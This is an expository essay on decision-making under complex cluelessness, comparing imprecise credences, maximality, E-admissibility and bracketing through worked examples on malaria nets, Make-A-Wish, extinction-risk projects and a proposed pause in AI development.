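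Greaves tentatively proposes imprecise credences as an account of complex cluelessness. On the orthodox view, each agent should settle on a probability and maximise expected value. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but it does not explain why people find these choices so uncomfortable. Greaves therefore explores the idea that rationality requires a credal set whose members differ on which act is best. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) doubts that this conveys how serious the problem is, because there are many rival rules for choosing with a credal set and it is unclear what having no idea what to do would mean.

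Greaves considers maximality under the name "liberal criterion" (Mogensen's "liberal rule" is E-admissibility). She objects that maximality permits both acts and so treats the donor like Buridan's ass between two equally good haystacks, a choice that should trouble nobody. But maximality does distinguish the two cases, since a small improvement to one option would settle the ass's choice but might not settle the donor's. Greaves prefers a supervaluationist rule like Rinard's, which makes it indeterminate whether either act is permissible. She also points out that people can face the same kind of conflict when choosing a job or deciding whether to have children, and that most people live with it. The discomfort about charity may therefore be excessive or have some other source.

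### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen's paper, a working paper in 2019 and a journal article in 2021, turns Greaves's suggestion into an argument about two particular charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, such as a day as Batman's sidekick, at an average cost of about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The comparison looks easy, but Mogensen argues that it is not, from premises that can be stated as follows:

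1. On any reasonable probability function, effects on the far future account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and ambiguous that a rational agent should have a wide credal set.
3. The set is wide enough to include a function that gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
4. Maximality is plausible enough that we cannot rule it out.

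Mogensen concludes that an agent who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer the malaria charity. It does not follow that Make-A-Wish is better, or that the two are equally good. The fourth premise is only that maximality may be correct, so the argument strictly shows only that we are not entitled to insist on the malaria charity. Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options, so either rule gives the same verdict on this pair.

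The first evidence for the second premise concerns population. Saving children's lives adds people directly, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Many studies find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so they are hard to combine. If the population does grow, it may put more strain on the natural world, but larger populations have also tended to produce more technical innovation. Ethicists also disagree about whether extra lives worth living are good in themselves. Fewer cases of malaria may also speed up economic growth by improving children's development, but the findings on this conflict too.

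All of this could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least 10⁸ lives. Extinction would then be as bad as losing 10¹⁶ lives. Suppose that a donation to the malaria charity saves one life but, according to some function in the credal set, raises the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁵ compared with a donation to Make-A-Wish. The expected loss is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10 lives, so Make-A-Wish does better by nine lives on that function, leaving aside the value of the wish. If another function implies that the donation lowers the risk by the same amount, the malaria charity does better by eleven lives on that one.

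A single function may also divide its probability between the two hypotheses. If it gives probability q to the harmful one, the malaria charity's advantage is 11 − 20q lives. This is one life when q is 1/2, as it would be in a case of simple cluelessness, and zero when q is 0.55. A credal set in which q runs from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore yields no preference, but one in which it runs from 0.3 to 0.5 favours the malaria charity. If the possible change in risk were a hundred times larger, the advantage would reach zero when q is 0.5005. The larger the long-run stakes, the less the life saved counts and the more the verdict depends on whether the credal set extends beyond 1/2 on the harmful side, which this calculation does not determine.

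### Adding more charities to the menu

Real donors have more than two options. Because maximality violates condition beta, adding a third charity might make giving to Make-A-Wish impermissible while giving to the malaria charity remains permissible. Mogensen conjectures that adding GiveWell's other top charities would not do this, because their long-run effects are just as uncertain.

E-admissibility might forbid giving to Make-A-Wish where maximality permits it. A probability function ranks Make-A-Wish above bed nets only if it gives a high probability to some harmful side effect of the nets, such as overpopulation. But a project aimed directly at that problem, such as family planning, would presumably do even better than Make-A-Wish under the same function. If there is such a project for every feared side effect, no function ranks Make-A-Wish first. The following table illustrates this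 with invented values, measured in lives relative to Make-A-Wish.

| Option | Function 1: overpopulation is the danger | Function 2: weaker public health services are the danger | Function 3: side effects are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | −9 | −9 | 11 |
| Family planning | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| Support for public health services | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each function ranks something above Make-A-Wish, so E-admissibility forbids giving to it. Maximality permits it, because each rival is worse under at least one function. But suppose the donor can divide the money equally between family planning and public health services, and half a donation does half as much good. The divided donation is worth 1 under every function, so maximality also forbids giving to Make-A-Wish. This is the mixture argument without a random device whose result the donor might refuse to accept.

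The result then depends on whether such projects exist. Mogensen is unsure that they do, because many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or made things worse, and a family planning programme may also have harmful side effects. If the two losses of 4 in the table were losses of 7, the divided donation would be worth −0.5 under the first two functions and would no longer eliminate Make-A-Wish. E-admissibility would then also permit Make-A-Wish if the credal set included the average of those two functions.

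### How wide should the credal set be?

Mogensen admits he has no proof that a rational agent's credal set must be wide enough for the third premise to hold. One proof could appeal to what the philosopher Roger White calls the Chance Grounding Thesis, according to which an agent's credences should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. Under this thesis, if we cannot rule out that bed nets are very likely to do long-run harm, some function in the set must treat that harm as very likely.

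But an example of Joyce's shows that the thesis is false. A coin with one black side and one grey side is drawn from an urn in which every coin biased towards grey is matched by another equally biased towards black. The coin could have any bias, but the agent's credence that it will land grey should be exactly 1/2. Ignorance of the chances is therefore not enough to justify a wide set. However, the example does not show that the set should be narrow for bed nets, because the agent knows how the urn was filled, while nobody knows of a similar symmetry between the arguments about population.

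Mogensen adds that people cannot always tell what their evidence is, and so may be unable to tell which probability functions it supports. The argument therefore relies largely on the intuition that the evidence is ambiguous enough to leave us clueless, and Mogensen puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies this. That is a lot to base on an intuition when many people have an equally strong intuition that saving a life is better than granting a wish.

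*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that Mogensen's paper understates our uncertainty because it leaves out considerations that nobody has thought of yet. But these considerations might not widen the set. Someone who has no idea which charity an unknown consideration favours could treat it as Greaves treats the hurricanes, and let the possibilities cancel out.

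### Precise but fragile credences

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis shares Mogensen's intuition about how wide imprecise credences would have to be, but thinks that credences should be precise. On this view, an agent can give a single best guess about whether population growth is good and add that the guess is fragile, meaning that more thought would probably change it. Cluelessness is simple when the uncertainty is resilient, as it is about which hand movements prevent hurricanes, which no amount of study will reveal. It is complex when study could improve the guess. On this account, the long-run effects of bed nets seem to need attention because investigating them may improve the estimate more than another study of how many deaths the nets prevent.

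Lewis also objects to how credal sets affect decisions. One function can block a comparison on which all the others agree, although people usually have some sense of which functions are more plausible. Because of belief inertia, new evidence may not bring that function into agreement with the rest. Suppose that several studies and then a systematic review all find that bed nets increase population growth. A function that treats such studies as weak enough evidence could still assign this conclusion a probability below 1/2. Lewis adds that nobody can tell by introspection which credal set is theirs, and that two equally reasonable candidates may lead to different verdicts.

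Defenders of imprecision can accept that some functions are more plausible than others. They reply that an agent who could assign each function an exact weight would have a single probability function, and that the evidence supports exact weights no better than it supported exact probabilities. If the agent's sense of plausibility is rough, it yields a range of weightings and so a narrower credal set. The malaria charity may or may not come out better on every function in that set. Defenders can also exclude very stubborn functions from the start, on grounds such as simplicity. Lewis thinks that excluding functions because they would resist the available evidence looks ad hoc.

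Lewis's most concrete evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017, knowing little about the countries involved, Lewis gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. None did, which gave Lewis a Brier score of 0.02. The Brier score measures error, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Lewis's average across all questions answered was about 0.23, and the median forecaster's was about 0.32. An agent who refused to compare bets on such questions would have passed up the gains Lewis made with these rough guesses.

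The evidence shows that precise guesses can be useful even when the person making them knows little. But a set of probabilities is not a random guess, because the available information still narrows the set. Success on questions that resolve within a year also does not show that people can judge the effects of population growth over thousands of years. Lewis grants that there are no results to check such judgements against, and relies on their similarity to short-term forecasts, which also combine several uncertain chains of inference into one estimate. The two sides disagree about how far this analogy extends.

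Trammell, quoted by Lewis, models people's guesses about a hard question as no better than chance until they have thought about it for some period, which may be a fraction of a second or thousands of years. Lewis takes the forecasting results to suggest that the period is usually short. If so, a donor who must choose immediately should give to the malaria charity, because even weak evidence is better than tossing a coin. If the period is long and the donor's credal set is wide, maximality permits the coin toss. Mogensen is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are correct, but knows of no decision theory that supports them while giving due weight to both the far future and the depth of our uncertainty.

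## What follows for longtermist priorities

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future largely determine which actions are best. A longtermist who accepts Mogensen's argument about the two charities may decide to give to neither, because each would affect the far future only by accident. They could instead fund projects that aim directly to improve the far future, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. Whether maximality requires anyone to support these projects depends on how predictable their effects are.

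### Projects aimed at the far future

Mogensen doubts that the maximality rule requires donors to support longtermist projects. His examples include campaigns to spread awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. There is no good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims, and none is likely to appear, because the effects would take too long for anyone to observe. Donors therefore have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where people can check them. This is a reason to think that donors are not obligated to support these projects, but not that supporting them is wrong.

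The opposing view is that the intended effects of an action are easier to predict than its side effects. Bed nets may change the risk of extinction as a side effect, whereas people who work on preventing extinction choose their methods for that purpose and can drop the ones that look harmful. Some longtermists add that certain events would determine the course of the future, which makes the value of those events easier to judge. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton et al., 2025) gives extinction as an example of bad "lock-in" and the creation of a benevolent superintelligence as an example of good lock-in.

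Whether maximality requires a donor to choose an extinction project over a malaria charity depends on how likely the project is to backfire. With the figures used earlier for bed nets, extinction counts as the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, and every donation is measured against one to Make-A-Wish. Suppose that a donation to an extinction project changes the risk by 10⁻¹³, a hundred times as much as a donation to the malaria charity does. It gains 1,000 lives if it works and loses 1,000 if it backfires. If the probability of backfiring is q, the expected value is 1,000 × (1 − 2q) lives. With q between 0.2 and 0.4, this is at least 200 lives, while the malaria charity is worth at most 11 on any probability function, so maximality requires the extinction project. But if q runs from 0.3 to 0.55, the project may be worth −100 lives, while the malaria charity is worth at least −9, so the donor may choose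 either. Raising the stakes would not change this, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow together.

Greaves and William MacAskill think longtermism survives this test. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that far-future effects are the most important determinant of how good our options are, and they defend a parallel thesis about what we ought to do. They take no position on whether imprecise credences are rational. But in a passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, they doubt that "any plausible degree of imprecision" would undermine their argument. For example, they don't think any reasonable credal set contains a function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. They admit that this is less clear than the claim that it would be unreasonable to have that function as one's precise credence.

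At about $4,500 per life, $100 given to the malaria charity saves roughly 0.022 lives, so ruling out a figure as low as 0.001 does not by itself put work on AI risk ahead. But the claim presumably rules out all lower figures too, including negative ones, and this matters more. Greaves and MacAskill are in effect denying that this work does more harm than good in expectation under any reasonable credence function.

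Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. Someone may know that extinction would be bad without knowing which actions make it less likely. They cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that attempts to steer towards a better future can easily backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone build a biological weapon. Warnings about catastrophe could give malicious people ideas. These examples show how harm could happen, but not how likely it is. They count against a requirement to support a project only if some reasonable probability function gives these harms enough weight to cancel the intended benefit.

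### The argument from unawareness

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that the range of reasonable evaluations is wide enough to affect every project. Many relevant futures have never occurred to anyone, and people have imagined others only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers many possible worlds, some much worse than others. DiGiovanni therefore evaluates a strategy under every plausible way of filling in the missing detail, which gives a range of expected values, and then compares strategies in a way that resembles the maximality rule.

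DiGiovanni's 2026 summary of the argument has three premises:

1. Preferring one act to another on impartial grounds requires a reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason in either direction, and we should not force a best guess.
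3. Because of unawareness, our understanding of any two acts' total consequences is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. This applies to bed nets, work on extinction risk and doing nothing. On those grounds, all of them are permissible and none is required.

Much of the support for the third premise comes from the history of effective altruism, whose members have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed the apparent value of a project. More such discoveries are probably to come. There is also little to constrain the probability of possibilities nobody has thought of, and the ones people do think of may be a biased sample, since people tend to pursue hypotheses they find interesting.

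DiGiovanni argues that unknown considerations do not cancel out, because each new discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered, so an exact balance would not last. Greaves and MacAskill (2025) reply that unawareness is another lack of information, and that people can make trade-offs without full information. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are trading off.

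Another objection is that people manage everyday decisions with coarse models and unforeseen possibilities, and nobody thinks they are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that a model is too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Everyday problems usually avoid this because people understand the mechanisms involved and have often succeeded before. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the third premise a matter of degree. It is easier to show that we understand the far future poorly than to show that we understand it too poorly to rank even one pair of acts.

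### A pause in AI development

Critics of maximality have tested it on a proposed pause in AI development. In their example, an agent assigns probabilities from 0.45 to 0.65 to the claim that a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. If the pause didn't reduce the risk, it would raise it by the same amount. Opposing the pause has the opposite effect to supporting it. A reduction in risk is worth 1 and an increase is worth −1.

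| Option | Expected value at 0.45 | Expected value at 0.51 | Expected value at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the pause | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Oppose the pause | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a range of 0.45 to 0.65, no option is better than another at every probability in the range, so all three are permissible. If the range is 0.51 to 0.65, supporting the pause is better than both opposing it and doing nothing at every probability, so it is the only permissible option.

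These verdicts depend only on the ends of the probability range, 0.45 and 0.65. Critics complain that this is as if the agent thought the probability was one or the other and nothing in between. The dependence is harmless, since a preference that holds at both ends also holds in between.

The more serious charge is that the rule discards information. When the stakes are equal, an agent whose credence that a pause would help ranges from 0.45 to 0.65 leans towards thinking it would, but has the same three permissible options as someone who knows nothing or someone whose credence is exactly 0.5. When the stakes are unequal, the lean makes a difference. The agent must support the pause if the possible reduction in risk is more than 1.22 times the possible increase (0.55/0.45), but must oppose it only if the increase is more than 1.86 times the reduction (0.65/0.35). Any inequality would settle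 the matter for someone with a credence of 0.5, while none would for someone with a range from 0 to 1. The information is therefore still in the credal set and can affect other choices, although the rule does not turn a mere lean into a preference.

### Is the rule too permissive?

If credal sets about the far future are as wide as DiGiovanni's argument implies, most large decisions resemble the pause with equal stakes, and maximality permits almost everything. Critics think this makes the rule useless where people most want guidance. Kollin and colleagues note that Mogensen himself, with the philosopher David Thorstad, has made a similar complaint about decision rules for imprecise credences, but reply that a credal set can describe someone's uncertainty accurately even if we dislike the choices that follow.

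Defenders can also say that the rule gives the correct answer. Some people find it obvious that some acts do more good than others. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can perceive the balance of total consequences directly. A belief about that balance is only as good as the beliefs about particular consequences that support it. This reply works better against intuitions about the total good than against intuitions about what to do, because many people who are sure they should save a child have never considered the effects a thousand years later.

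Elliott Thornley tries to narrow the options without giving up imprecise credences. His essay, which won a competition reported in *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026), develops the argument from mixtures. Suppose that doing nothing about the pause is worth −0.01. At every probability, either supporting or opposing the pause is better than doing nothing. Tossing a fair coin between them is worth exactly 0, so it is better than doing nothing under every probability function. Thornley proposes that agents exclude options that are never best, and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one function.

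Jesse Clifton, who judged the competition with Mogensen and DiGiovanni, liked the argument but was not persuaded to give such options much weight. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best under one function and terrible under another that recommends leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton would not let such weak support override other moral views, and doubts that people can identify these options in practice. Even so, identifying one option that a mixture beats under every function would justify at least one impartial preference. In the example, the agent would still be free to support or oppose the pause.

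### One outlying function

The earlier objection that an arbitrary outlier can decide the verdict comes from Magnus Vinding's essay on degrees of justification. In the pause example, all three options are permissible if the range starts at 0.499, but only support is permissible if it starts at 0.501. No one can locate the lower end of their own range that precisely. Raising the upper end from 0.65 to 0.99 doesn't change which options are permissible.

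Other decision rules also have sharp thresholds. E-admissibility gives the same verdicts as maximality in both cases, while Gamma-maximin switches from doing nothing to supporting the pause. An agent with a single precise credence would switch from opposing the pause at 0.499 to supporting it at 0.501, but near that threshold the agent's expected gain or loss from the pause is almost zero. The real difficulty for maximality is that an agent may decline to support the pause because one credence function gives an expected loss of 0.002, even though another gives an expected gain of 0.30.

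Vinding suggests that preferences should come in degrees. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The value of supporting the pause ranges from −0.10 to 0.30, so its midpoint is 0.10 and its half-width is 0.20. The value of doing nothing is always 0. The preference for supporting the pause over doing nothing therefore has degree 0.5, where 1 is a full preference. If the lower probability is 0.499, the degree is about 0.99, so crossing the threshold of 0.5 makes little difference.

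In comments published by Aldred and Tremlett, Mogensen took the objections to maximality seriously but was unsure how to understand the alternative. Whether to prefer one act to another seems to be a yes-or-no question. Clifton thought that the edges of real credal sets are too vague to show which option is preferable even to some degree, and also pointed out that the formula's ranking can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose that option A has values of 3, 0 and 0 under three functions, and option B has values of 0, 1 and 1. The midpoints are 1.5 and 0.5, which favours A. Then add an event that will happen whatever the agent does, with values of 0, 5 and −5 under the same functions. The totals are 3, 5 and −5 for A, and 0, 6 and −4 for B, so the midpoints become 0 and 1, which favours B. Maximality avoids this problem because it depends on the difference between the options under each function,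 which the added event leaves unchanged.

Clifton prefers the midpoint of the differences, which is also unaffected by such additions but can rank options in a circle. The judges said the competition had not significantly changed their minds, but this is only weak evidence for the argument, since one judge, DiGiovanni, wrote it and it builds on work by the other two.

### When several options are permissible

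If no other reason bears on the choice, an agent with several permissible options may simply pick one. This is safest when the agent chooses only once. Suppose that a donor funds a campaign for a pause one year and a campaign against it the next. Neither donation is wrong on its own. But if their effects cancel out and each costs money, making both is worse than making neither under every credence function in the donor's set. As with Elga's two bets, the donor needs to choose a plan and keep to it.

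The agent may also look for more evidence. A study that raised the lower probability from 0.45 to 0.51 would settle the question of the pause. This response assumes that evidence can narrow the credal set, which belief inertia may prevent, and that the research has no long-run effects that are just as hard to judge. DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of acts, so if it is correct, funding research is permissible but not required. For those who want to pursue research, DiGiovanni suggests studying how well forecasting methods perform in fields where people have discovered important new considerations more or less often.

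The agent could also appeal to other moral reasons. DiGiovanni stresses that the argument concerns only impartial altruism, so honesty and compassion can still guide choice. But these reasons must count separately from expected value rather than being added to it. Suppose the agent has promised to support the pause. The promise can decide the matter if it applies independently. If it only adds 0.05 to the value of support, the range becomes −0.05 to 0.35, and support is still worse than doing nothing under some probability functions.

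Bracketing, proposed by Kollin and colleagues, sets aside the people for whom the agent cannot tell which option is better. In their version of the charity example, bed nets are worth 10 to one child and a wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability of running out is 0.3 if the agent donates to Make-A-Wish, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the agent donates to the malaria charity. The wish donation is therefore worth 6 in total and the malaria donation between −60 and 15, so maximality permits both. With future generations set aside, the malaria donation is better, because it is worth 10 and the wish donation is worth 1.

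There are two ways to bracket. Bottom-up bracketing considers people one at a time and drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. The next example, in which the agent has no idea how likely an event is, shows why Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version.

| Option | Ann, Bob and Cat if the event happens | Ann, Bob and Cat if it does not | Total either way |
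|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Whether A or B is better for Bob depends on the event, and the same is true for Cat. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves both out and favors A because it is better for Ann, even though B produces more good whatever happens. Top-down bracketing keeps all three people and favors B, because B is clearly better for the group. The essay that shared second place with Vinding's defends the bottom-up version by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individuals, not groups.

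Both versions of bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, since they may set aside different people in different comparisons. An agent who follows such a ranking might make a series of trades and end up with something worse than they had at the start. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by applying bracketing to whole plans, after excluding any plan that involves a choice with worse total consequences. They concede that the resulting rule may fail to recommend gathering information even when that seems necessary.

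Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits. This goes further than maximality, which may permit a donor to fund work on extinction risk instead of bed nets. Under bracketing, that donation could be wrong if its effects on future people are set aside and the bed nets do more for people alive now.

The conclusion assumes that the agent can identify the same people across options, although most acts change who will be born. In the competition comments, Mogensen raises a related problem by giving the name "Twiggy" to whoever would be at level 20 under one of the options. In the table above, A is certain to be worse than B for Twiggy, even though it is unclear which option is better for Bob or for Cat. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead of people. DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper, doubts that the best-motivated versions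 of bracketing will give much guidance. A donation to the malaria charity seems good for some far-future people and bad for others. If it is clear which option is better for each of them but not which is better for them on balance, bottom-up bracketing cannot set them aside, so the donor still has no answer.
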